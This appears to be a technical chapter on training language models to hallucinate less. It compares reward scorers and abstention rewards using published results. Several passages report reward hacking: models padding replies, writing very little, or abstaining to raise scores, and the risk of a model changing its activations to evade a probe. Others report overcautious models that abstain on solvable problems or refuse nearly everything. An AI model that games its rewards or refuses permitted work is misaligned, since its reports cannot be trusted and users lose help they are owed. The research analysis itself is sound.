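The most reliable way to score a branch is to check its final answer against an answer key, which takes almost no compute. An exact comparison rejects some correct answers because they are worded differently. For example, it would reject "James Gadsden, the American minister" if the key contains only "Gadsden". Developers often have a second model compare the meanings instead.

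Grading with an answer key also gives full marks to a lucky guess, and to a right answer surrounded by false details. It doesn't work for a biography, which contains dozens of claims and has no single correct version. It is useful only in training, since a deployed system has no key.

### Checking against retrieved documents

A retrieval scorer searches for documents on the subject and uses a model to compare the reply with them. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used this method to compute a training reward, which they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward. Before training, they collected up to ten web pages for each question. For each reply, their system selects the eight most relevant passages, and a 32-billion-parameter model checks the whole reply against them. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

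The main alternative, VeriScore, splits the reply into claims, checks each one and rewards the percentage that the documents support. Checking the whole reply at once was two to four times as fast. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-8B using GRPO with each reward, and with a third that rates overall quality from 0 to 10. They also tried DPO, which trains a model to prefer the better of two stored replies. The long-form column gives the share of false claims in biographies and other descriptions, and the short-form column gives the share of wrong answers on two question sets. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the model's replies to those of a reference model.

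| Training | Long-form: false claims | Short-form: wrong answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary retrieval reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

By the paper's calculation, the binary reward cut long-form hallucination by 39.3%, mostly by removing false claims. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Rewarding general quality made long-form hallucination worse. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the quality rating by only 0.1.

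VeriScore reduced hallucination almost as much in long replies but made them less useful. A model can raise its percentage of supported claims by adding safe generalities or irrelevant true statements. Such padding doesn't help under the binary reward, because one contradiction still brings the score to zero. But the model can avoid contradictions by writing very little. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak, replies became short and uninformative. A stronger penalty prevented this.

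"I don't know" doesn't contradict any document, so it earns the same reward as a right answer. On PopQA, a set of questions, many about obscure subjects, the trained model abstained 55.2% of the time. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, though most of those answers were still wrong. When told to guess, it was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not lost the facts it knew.

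The scorer also misses some errors by design. A false claim gets full reward if none of the selected passages mentions it, which is most likely for obscure facts, where models hallucinate most. Scoring takes considerable compute too, since a large model has to read several passages for every rollout.

### Agreement among samples

When a model lacks a fact, its answers tend to vary from one attempt to the next. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a score that needs neither documents nor an answer key. They sample ten answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do in reply to a question about the capital of France. Another model judges these implications. In its simplest form, the semantic entropy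 is then

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. The eight replies to the Gadsden question, divided four, three and one, give 0.97. Eight different answers would give 2.08, and eight identical ones would give 0. A high value means that the system should probably abstain. It is a score for the question as a whole, so it doesn't say which branch to choose.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions. They used AUROC to measure how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79. The same calculation on exact wording rather than meaning got 0.69, as did a classifier trained on the models' internal states. Asking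 the model whether its answer was true got 0.70.

Grouping answers by meaning can separate answers that agree. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method counted these as different answers and flagged a probable error. For longer replies such as biographies, the system also has to split the text into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers to those questions. Checking each claim therefore takes several times as much computation as generating the original sentence.

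A more basic problem is that a model can repeat the same mistake every time. If all eight branches name Trist, the entropy is zero and the answer looks certain. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such errors, which include misconceptions learned from the training text.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called a model's most likely answer a self-consistent error if it was wrong and 15 random samples all meant the same thing. Semantic entropy detected these errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since answers that always agree have no entropy. More worryingly, on a set of science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.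 Checking for agreement could therefore miss a growing share of errors as models improve.

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) used agreement to score each branch during training. The model writes an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as an abstention. For each question, it samples ten replies and groups the answers by meaning. A reply earns the confidence reward if it is marked "sure" and its group has at least five members, or if it is marked "unsure" and its group has fewer than five. The model learns to predict from a single attempt how far its other attempts would agree.

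With eight replies the threshold would be four, so a "sure" reply naming Trist would earn the reward and a "sure" reply naming Gadsden would not. An and Xu partly offset this by adding a separate reward for matching the correct answer. If the two rewards have equal weight, "sure" replies naming Trist and Gadsden earn the same total, and an "unsure" reply naming Gadsden earns the most.

The accuracy reward was also essential because, without it, the model abstained on nearly everything. The model could earn the confidence reward by producing scattered wrong answers and marking them all "unsure".

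An and Xu trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on one set of questions and tested them on three others. Their reliability score, out of 100, rewards a model for answering the questions that the original model got right and abstaining on the rest. On general trivia, the Llama model scored 70.8, against 65.0 for a version trained with one entropy score for the whole question. The Qwen model scored 81.1 against 72.0. The method also scored best on the other two new sets, though supervised training did better on the kind of question used in training. The added caution also led to fewer right answers. On questions people had typed into Google, Llama's share of correct answers fell from 37.1% to 21.7%.

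### Trained reward models and judges

A reward model takes a question and a reply and returns a numerical score. Training one requires many labelled examples, but afterwards each score takes only one pass through the model. Some reward models score only finished answers, while others score each step, which lets a search drop a bad branch early. KCTS and HaluSearch use scorers of this general kind.

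A reward model is usually a language model itself, so it also lacks some facts. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) studied how it scores answers that depend on those facts. They trained reward models on questions with right and wrong answers, and varied only the unfamiliar examples, those about facts missing from the underlying model. When the unfamiliar examples were all correct answers, the reward model learned to give high scores by default to unfamiliar answers at test time, whether they were true or false. When the unfamiliar examples were all wrong answers, it learned to give low scores by default.

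A high default score for unfamiliar claims is dangerous in training because it rewards the model for inventing details on the subjects it knows least about. A low default is safer, though it penalises some true claims. Kang and colleagues therefore propose a "conservative reward model". They sample replies from the same base model that will become the scorer, label them against reliable sources, and train the scorer on those labels. Most of the base model's claims about unfamiliar subjects are false, so the scorer learns to give unfamiliar claims low scores. Replies from a stronger model would contain true claims that are unfamiliar to the scorer, and training on them would teach it to give unfamiliar claims high scores.

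They tested this with Llama 2 7B on biographies and on plots of films and books. The labels gave 2 points for each true fact and took away 3 for each false one, so a claim was worth including only if it had more than a 60% chance of being true. They compared the conservative scorer with one trained on replies from GPT-3.5. On unfamiliar subjects, only the GPT-3.5 version greatly overestimated the reward. Models trained with the two scorers stated about the same number of true facts, but the one trained with the conservative scorer stated far fewer false ones. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, a model without this training described a small yellow dog and its owner. The model trained with the conservative scorer said only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

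Cheng and colleagues similarly built HaluSearch's smaller scorers from the same models that wrote the answers. Kang and colleagues' result is a reason to prefer this approach, although a scorer with little knowledge can't pick out an obscure true answer.

Many systems skip the training and prompt a strong model to judge. Using several judges does not reliably reduce errors, because judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight judge models. A majority vote makes matters worse if it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than it does true ones.

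Suppose that a quarter of the wrong branches are plausible, and that each judge accepts these 80% of the time and never accepts the others. One judge then accepts 20% of all wrong branches, as in the earlier example. A large panel accepts every plausible one, or 25% of all wrong branches. The panel also accepts all the right branches, compared with 90% for one judge, but the share of accepted branches that are right still falls from 53% to 50%. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on the mathematics problems but not on GPQA's science questions.

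### Probes on the model's internal states

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and estimates, for instance, the probability that a claim is false. Since the model computes the activations anyway, a probe requires very little extra computation. It can work only if the activations contain information about truth that the model doesn't already use in its answers.

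*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the company Goodfire, built a training reward from probes. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, replied to about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the claims in those replies by web search, and its verdicts became the training labels. One probe locates each claim in the text and another estimates whether it is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma gets a separate prompt asking it to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and the reward combines those scores with ratings for clarity and relevance.

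The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. That figure includes much more than training:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims without help | 10 |
| Corrections already in the text improve what follows | 35 |
| The corrections and retractions fix flagged claims | 13 |

The largest part of the reduction fits the snowballing account, in which one early error leads to others. But it depends on the probes running while the model writes, and much of it needs no training. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's shorter summary of the work, reports that inserting corrections from the untrained model already gave a 24.9-point reduction of this kind. A developer who trained the model and then removed the probes would keep only the 10-point reduction.

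Prasad and colleagues put the cost of computing the rewards for 300 training steps at $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for using Gemini to check everything by web search. The probes also outperformed Gemma's own written judgements. When each method chose the best of 256 corrections or retractions for each false claim, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choices based on Gemma's ratings of its own attempts from 1 to 10. So the activations held information that was missing from Gemma's ratings.

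In the trained model's replies, the probes found only 56% to 61% of the false claims, and 85% to 88% of the claims they flagged were false. Of the false claims they found, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so some of Gemini's mistakes could count as successes, although the team also checked samples by hand.

Training against a probe also risks teaching the model to change its activations so that the probe no longer detects falsehoods. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model during training, so the trained model could raise its reward only by changing the text it wrote. After 360 training steps, the reward probes worked equally well on the activations of the original and trained models, so there was no sign of evasion. Longer training could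 give a different result.

Probes detect self-consistent errors, which a model repeats, better than agreement does, but they still detect them less well than other errors. For probes tested on the same kind of question they were trained on, Tan and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on the rest. Different models seldom repeat the same mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read each answer, trained another probe on its activations, and combined the two probes' scores. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

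## Rewarding "I don't know"

After a scorer sorts a model's replies into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, each category must be given a numerical reward for training. These rewards determine how confident the model should be before it answers.

### The answer threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and an abstention earns a. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

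$$p - \lambda(1-p) = (1+\lambda)p - \lambda$$

Answering pays better than abstaining when this average is above a, which means

$$p > \frac{a+\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. With no penalty for errors and no reward for abstaining, the threshold is 0, so the model should always guess. A penalty of 1 raises it to 0.5, and a penalty of 3 raises it to 0.75. Rewarding abstentions also raises the threshold. For example, with a penalty of 1 and a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know", the threshold is 0.65.

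These are two ways of adjusting the same confidence threshold for answering. Rewards of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.3 for "I don't know" give the same threshold as rewards of 1, −1.86 and 0. Both sets also produce the same advantages in GRPO, because it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any shift or rescaling.

The model never calculates p during training. GRPO in effect estimates it from the group. Suppose a model gives eight replies to a question, of which two are right, four are wrong and two are abstentions. The advantages are then:

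| Rewards: right / wrong / abstain | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 / −1 / 0 | 0.50 | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| 1 / −1 / 0.3 | 0.65 | +1.36 | −0.96 | +0.55 |
| 1 / −3 / 0 | 0.75 | +1.26 | −0.98 | +0.70 |

With rewards of 1, 0 and 0, training discourages an abstention as strongly as a wrong answer. In the other rows it encourages abstention, because only two of the six attempted answers (33%) were right, which is below all three thresholds. If five of the six had been right, abstentions would have had a negative advantage in every row.

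Right answers always get the largest advantage, so training continues to favour them. But a higher penalty makes training encourage right answers somewhat less and abstentions more.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) traces the three-way reward to Godin and colleagues, who proposed it for question answering in 2019.

### TruthRL: one point either way

The best-known recent version is *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and the University of Virginia. *TruthRL* used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It then tested the models on CRAG and three other sets, both from memory and with retrieved documents. A larger Llama model compared each answer with the answer key.

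They compared TruthRL with a binary reward, which gives −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers, and with R-Tuning, a form of supervised training. In their version of R-Tuning, the model answers each training question 256 times, and "I don't know" becomes the target answer if every attempt is wrong. The table gives Llama's averages over the four question sets, in percent.

| Training | From memory: right / wrong / abstained | With documents: right / wrong / abstained |
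|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 | 40.1 / 48.8 / 11.1 |
| Binary reward | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |

The paper's headline result is that TruthRL cut hallucination by 28.9 points compared with the binary reward when both had documents. Right answers also fell by 7.8 points, from 52.2% to 44.4%, so about a fifth of the added abstentions replaced answers that would have been right.

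When given documents, Llama trained with TruthRL gave 35.3 percentage points fewer wrong answers and 6.7 points more right ones than the untrained model. Without documents, its right answers fell slightly, and Qwen gave fewer right answers both with and without documents. The binary reward increased right answers in every case, so Llama's increase probably came from practice in answering questions, not from the reward for abstaining. The reliable effect of TruthRL's three-way reward is to turn wrong answers into abstentions.

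Many of those abstentions were well placed. On CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the Llama model trained with TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong 15.5% of the time. Models trained with the binary reward or on the correct answers alone were wrong on nearly all of these questions.

A larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, improved less. On CRAG with documents, its wrong answers fell from 27.1% to 18.2%, and its right answers rose from 56.2% to 58.2%. It already abstained on about a sixth of the questions before training.

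The threshold also explains why the scorer had to accept different wordings. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with exact text matching, many right answers were marked wrong. The measured chance of being right fell, so abstaining became the better choice, and the trained model gave almost no right answers.

### Reinforced hesitation: raising the penalty

TruthRL fixes the threshold at 0.5, but a wrong answer about a drug dose can do far more harm than a right one does good. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained separate models with different penalties for wrong answers, a method they call reinforced hesitation.

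They first tested whether a prompt could get models to say "I don't know" without further training. They told eleven large models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, that "I don't know" scored 0 and that an error would lose up to 100 points. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model ever abstained. The penalty had more effect on harder science questions, where GPT-4o's abstentions rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% with the highest. On one mathematics problem, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the question was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then gave a wrong answer.

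Training worked much better. The table shows two experiments, one with Qwen3.5 4B on hard competition mathematics and one with the smaller Qwen3 1.7B on multiple-choice medical questions. Figures are percentages.

| Penalty | Threshold | Mathematics: right / wrong / abstained | Medicine: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5 / 11.4 / 0.1 | 50.1 / 49.9 / 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6 / 6.3 / 6.1 | 31.9 / 21.9 / 46.2 |
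| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8 / 6.1 / 8.2 | 15.9 / 5.2 / 78.9 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8 / 5.2 / 13.0 | 6.3 / 0.9 / 92.8 |

In mathematics, a penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the wrong answers and lowered the share of right answers by less than one percentage point. In medicine, the same penalty removed more than half of the wrong answers but also over a third of the right ones. The medical questions are closer to factual recall, so they are the better guide to how many right answers would be lost by using this reward to reduce hallucination. The models also differ in size and ability, which may explain part of the gap.

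A penalty of 10 reduced right answers even more. The medical model abstained on over 99% of questions, and the mathematics model's right answers fell to 62.9%. The medical result makes sense given the threshold of 0.91, because none of the medical models was right that often, even on the questions it answered.

Mohamadi and colleagues checked whether the models abstained on the right questions by giving the same questions to the model trained without a penalty. In mathematics, the model trained with a penalty of 1 had mostly abstained on 154 of 2,538 problems. The unpenalised model got 33.6% of its attempts at these right, compared with 88.5% on the full set. In medicine the difference was smaller, 37.6% compared with 50.1%. In both subjects, the unpenalised model's accuracy on the abstained questions was below the threshold of 0.5, so on average abstaining was the correct choice under that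 penalty.

Some abstentions were excessive. In a third experiment, on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, the unpenalised model solved one puzzle on every attempt, while the model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on it 71.9% of the time. In one attempt, the penalised model followed the same reasoning almost to the solution, then stopped, citing the time spent and the complexity. The team examined 44 abstentions, and in 59% of them the model gave reasons of this kind. This was partly due to the prompt, which included instructions to abstain if the problem seemed too complex or if the model could not finish within a length limit. Even so, the example shows that a penalty can train a model to stop searching too early.

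#### Stating confidence instead

Another approach trains the model to state its confidence along with its answer, and leaves the confidence threshold for abstaining to be set after training. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct and on how closely the stated confidence matches the outcome. If the confidence were perfectly calibrated, abstaining below the threshold would work as well as reinforced hesitation.

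The two methods performed similarly in mathematics when the penalty was 1. At a penalty of 10, both gave wrong answers less than 3% of the time, but the confidence method answered only 42.7% of questions correctly, against 62.9% for reinforced hesitation. Many of the confidence method's right answers had a stated confidence below 0.91. Its advantage is that it can use one trained model for every penalty, while reinforced hesitation needs a new model for each.

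Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train a single model for all penalties by stating the penalty in the prompt and varying it during training. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. This is a problem for Kalai and colleagues, who favour stating the scoring rule in each question, because a model may learn a compromise instead of adjusting to the rule.

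#### Trying again after an abstention

A system can also use an abstention as a signal to search further. On the logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 1 answered 77.5% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and abstained on 19.5%. Mohamadi and colleagues then had it retry each puzzle until it gave an answer, up to 64 times. Right answers rose to 92.5% and wrong answers to 7%, and abstentions almost disappeared. A majority vote over repeated answers from the unpenalised model was right on about 88% of the puzzles.

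So training a model to abstain can help direct extra computation. But the retries replaced nearly all the abstentions with answers, and searching more branches has the same effect with any imperfect scorer. Retrying also helps less with facts the model never learned than with puzzles it can work out.

### Changing the reward for abstaining

Jha and colleagues kept the penalty for errors at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining instead. They used GRPO to train two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The table gives percentages.

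| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.38 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

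The results follow the threshold formula fairly well. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at a threshold of 0.25 there is no reason to abstain, and neither model did. Granite was right slightly less than half the time before training. If it can't tell easy questions from hard ones, it should abstain on nearly everything once the threshold reaches 0.5.

Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, but the comparison with the untrained models is less encouraging. With an abstention reward of 0, Qwen gave about as many wrong answers as before training, and its share of right answers fell by almost 10 points. With a reward of 0.3, wrong answers fell by 17 points and right answers by 17.4. Qwen's accuracy on the questions it answered (its selective accuracy) rose from 71% to 82%.

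Training can also fail because the model never abstains in the first place. Before training, Granite said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems, even though the prompt allowed it. GRPO can reinforce only responses that the model samples. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, Granite answered 66% of the problems correctly, up from 46%, and never abstained.

To get around this, Jha and colleagues first used supervised training in which 30% of the target answers, chosen at random, were "I don't know". They then applied GRPO with an abstention reward of −0.5. After both stages, Granite answered 35% of questions correctly, answered 26% incorrectly and abstained on 39%, which halved the untrained model's error rate. Compared with GRPO alone, the extra stage reduced wrong answers by only 8 percentage points and right answers by 31. Choosing the targets at random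 was probably part of the problem, since it teaches a model to abstain on questions it can answer.

### KARL: rewarding abstention only when every attempt fails

A fixed reward gives the model the same points for abstaining whether it usually answers the question correctly or never does. GRPO partly corrects for this by comparing responses within each group, but several methods also adjust the incentive according to whether the model seems able to answer the question.

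TruthRL tested a version of this. It used the 256 attempts per question to label questions as unknown before training, and raised the reward for abstaining on those questions to 1. For Llama with documents, the average share of right answers fell from 44.4% to 42.1%, while the share of wrong answers stayed about the same, possibly because labels made before training go out of date as the model changes.

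Throughout training, *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) updates its estimate of the model's knowledge. It treats a question as within that knowledge if at least one reply in the current group is right. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1. An abstention earns 1 if the question is outside the model's knowledge and loses 1 otherwise.

The rule rewards lucky guesses. If the model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, and the rule then penalises abstaining on a question the model usually gets wrong. A reply that abstains earns the point only if all the others fail. If the other seven all attempt an answer, answering therefore earns more reward on average than abstaining whenever p, the chance of being right, is greater than (1 − p)⁷. This is true above about 20%, a much lower threshold than the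 50% under the fixed reward.

KARL also trains in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the adaptive reward and the other half use a binary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This lets the model improve its answers before abstaining becomes attractive. In the second stage, all questions use the adaptive reward.

Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. These are the results on other questions from the same set, answered from memory, in percent:

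| Reward | Llama: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Binary | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 |
| Fixed three-way, as in TruthRL | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

After training with KARL, both models gave more right answers and far fewer wrong ones than with no training. For Llama, right answers rose by 4 points and wrong answers fell by 38.6.

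Its advantage over the fixed reward depends on how much errors matter. Llama's rate of right answers rose by 7.8 points and its rate of wrong answers by 5.2, which is an improvement if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Qwen's rates rose by 14.4 and 19.1 points, so the fixed reward was better for Qwen if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good.

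Gao and colleagues rank KARL first using a reliability score that heavily favours answering. Qwen scores 51.3 with KARL, 37.0 with the binary reward and 26.0 with the fixed reward. The binary reward therefore ranks above the fixed reward, even though Qwen is wrong on 63% of questions with the binary reward and 5.1% with the fixed reward.

Further tests suggest that the two-stage schedule mattered more than the adaptive reward. When Llama trained with the adaptive reward throughout, it answered 36.0% of questions correctly and 14.0% incorrectly, close to the fixed reward's results. When the first stage used only the binary reward, Llama stopped abstaining. The second stage could not bring abstentions back because the samples contained none to reinforce.

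### AWA-RL: a refusal reward for search agents

A search agent is a model that looks up documents in several rounds before it answers. Whether it can answer depends on both what it finds and what it remembers. Because searching takes many steps and refusing takes only one, a poorly chosen reward can teach the agent to refuse without searching.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, developed abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL) for these agents. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the reward for a refusal depends on the question. Before this training begins, an agent trained without an abstention reward attempts each question several times. Its success rate p sets the basic refusal reward:

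$$R_{\text{base}} = 1 - \max(p,\,0.05)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent γ, which the paper calls the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent succeeds on 40% of its attempts at a question. With γ = 1, refusing earns 0.60 and answering earns 0.40 on average, so refusing is better. With γ = 0.2, refusing earns only 0.17, so answering is better. In general, answering earns more on average when the success rate is above 50% for γ = 1, or above about 25% for γ = 0.2.

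A correction then adjusts the reward if the agent refuses more or less often than expected across a batch of questions:

$$r_{\text{refuse}} = R_{\text{base}} - P(E), \qquad E = \frac{\text{observed refusal rate} - \text{expected rate}}{\text{expected rate}}$$

The expected rate is the average of R_base over the batch. When refusals are too frequent, the correction is

$$P(E) = \frac{E}{E_{\max}}\,(R_{\text{base}}+1)$$

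where E_max is the value E would take if the agent refused everything. When refusals are too rare, P(E) = E(1 − R_base), which is negative and so raises the reward. Suppose the formula predicts refusals on 20% of questions, but the agent refuses 60%. Then E is 2, E_max is 4, and the reward for refusing the question above drops from 0.17 to −0.42. If the agent refused everything, the reward would be −1, and if it refused nothing, the reward would be 1.

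Zhang and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2.5 7B on three sets of questions that each require several facts from Wikipedia. In the main setting, the model first learned from 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. The table gives average percentages, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the other two.

| Refusal reward | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
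| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9 | 19.3 | 33.8 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 48.4 | 21.0 | 30.6 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 38.3 |

With γ = 0.2, AWA-RL lowered the share of wrong answers by 15.7 points and the share of right ones by 2.3 points. The fixed reward of 0.2 led to nearly the same share of wrong answers but reduced the share of right ones by 6.4 points. This is good evidence that adapting the reward to the question helps. The benefit shrinks as the agent becomes more cautious. At γ = 0.5, AWA-RL gave 1.5 points more right answers than the fixed reward of 0.4, but also 1.7 points more wrong ones.

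Without the 5,000 example searches, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 still gave 45.9% right answers, while a fixed reward of just 0.05 produced an agent that refused 99.9% of questions. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had unpredictable effects. When they made up 30% of the data, the agent refused 52.2% of test questions if it had started without the example searches and 1.8% if it had started with them.

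Estimating p requires a full set of attempts at the training questions before training starts, and the estimate stays fixed afterwards. The agent may improve on some questions more than others, and the batch correction doesn't account for these differences. Zhang and colleagues also removed questions that the model always or never answered correctly in a trial run, so the agent learned when to refuse from questions that the model had answered correctly only some of the time.

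### TIAR: strengthening the signal within each group

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, estimate knowledge from the share of right answers among the attempts in each group, leaving out abstentions. This makes better use of the group than KARL's test of whether any reply was right, and it needs no trial run. They start with the same rewards as TruthRL, calculate the GRPO advantages, and then change the advantage of the abstentions only:

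$$A_{\text{abstain}}' = A_{\text{abstain}} + k(1-2\hat{p})$$

Here p̂ is the share of attempted answers that were right, and k, normally 1, sets the strength of the change. In the example with two right answers, four wrong answers and two abstentions, p̂ is one third, so the advantage of each abstention rises from 0.30 to 0.63. If every attempted answer had been right, the change would have lowered the advantage by 1.

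Putting 1 − 2p̂ directly into the reward would be simpler, but it would raise the group's average and reduce the advantage of the right answers, in this example from 1.51 to 1.35. When Pan and colleagues tried it, accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with the fixed reward. Changing only the abstentions avoids this.

The adjustment is positive when fewer than half of the attempts are right and negative when more than half are, so the threshold stays at 0.5, as in TruthRL. TIAR strengthens the incentive that the fixed reward already creates.

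The measured gains are small. Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 656 questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, which mixes answerable questions with ones that have no known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. The main measure is an F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained with the share of its abstentions that were justified. For Llama, TIAR had a higher F1 score than the fixed reward on 17 of the benchmark's 31 parts. It had higher accuracy on 11 of the 24 parts that measure accuracy, and average accuracy was nearly unchanged, at 72.6% against 72.7%.

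The paper reports that TIAR had the best F1 score in five of six categories, but this counts a category if TIAR came first or tied for first using either model. TIAR led or tied in two categories using Llama and three using Qwen. Each result comes from a single training run. Llama's scores got worse at k = 0.3 and recovered at 0.5 and 1, which suggests that chance differences between runs may be as large as TIAR's advantage over the fixed reward.

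## Training on branching rollouts

TruthRL, KARL and most of the other reward schemes above score a whole answer at once. GRPO then applies the same advantage to every token in that answer, including tokens that had no effect on the outcome. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. If a reply correctly recalls the Gadsden Purchase and then wrongly names Trist, the update makes both less likely. The update also reinforces invented details in a reply that still ends with the correct name, Gadsden.

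When several rollouts branch from the same unfinished text, their average reward estimates the value of that text. Alternative next steps from the same point are called siblings, and comparing their estimated values shows which ones lead to better answers. This doesn't require a separate reward model for steps.

### A tree with two first steps

Suppose a model starts its reply to the Gadsden question in two ways, and the training system samples four endings for each. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0.

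| First step | Endings | Value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The deal is known as the Gadsden Purchase." | right, right, wrong, abstain | 0.25 | +0.5 |
| B: "It came five years after the war with Mexico." | wrong, wrong, wrong, abstain | −0.75 | −0.5 |

The eight rewards average −0.25, which is the estimated value of the question before either step. Each step's advantage is its value minus that average, so training makes A more likely and B less likely. Sentence B is true, but step credit depends on where a sentence leads, and B leads the model towards Trist, who negotiated the treaty that ended the war.

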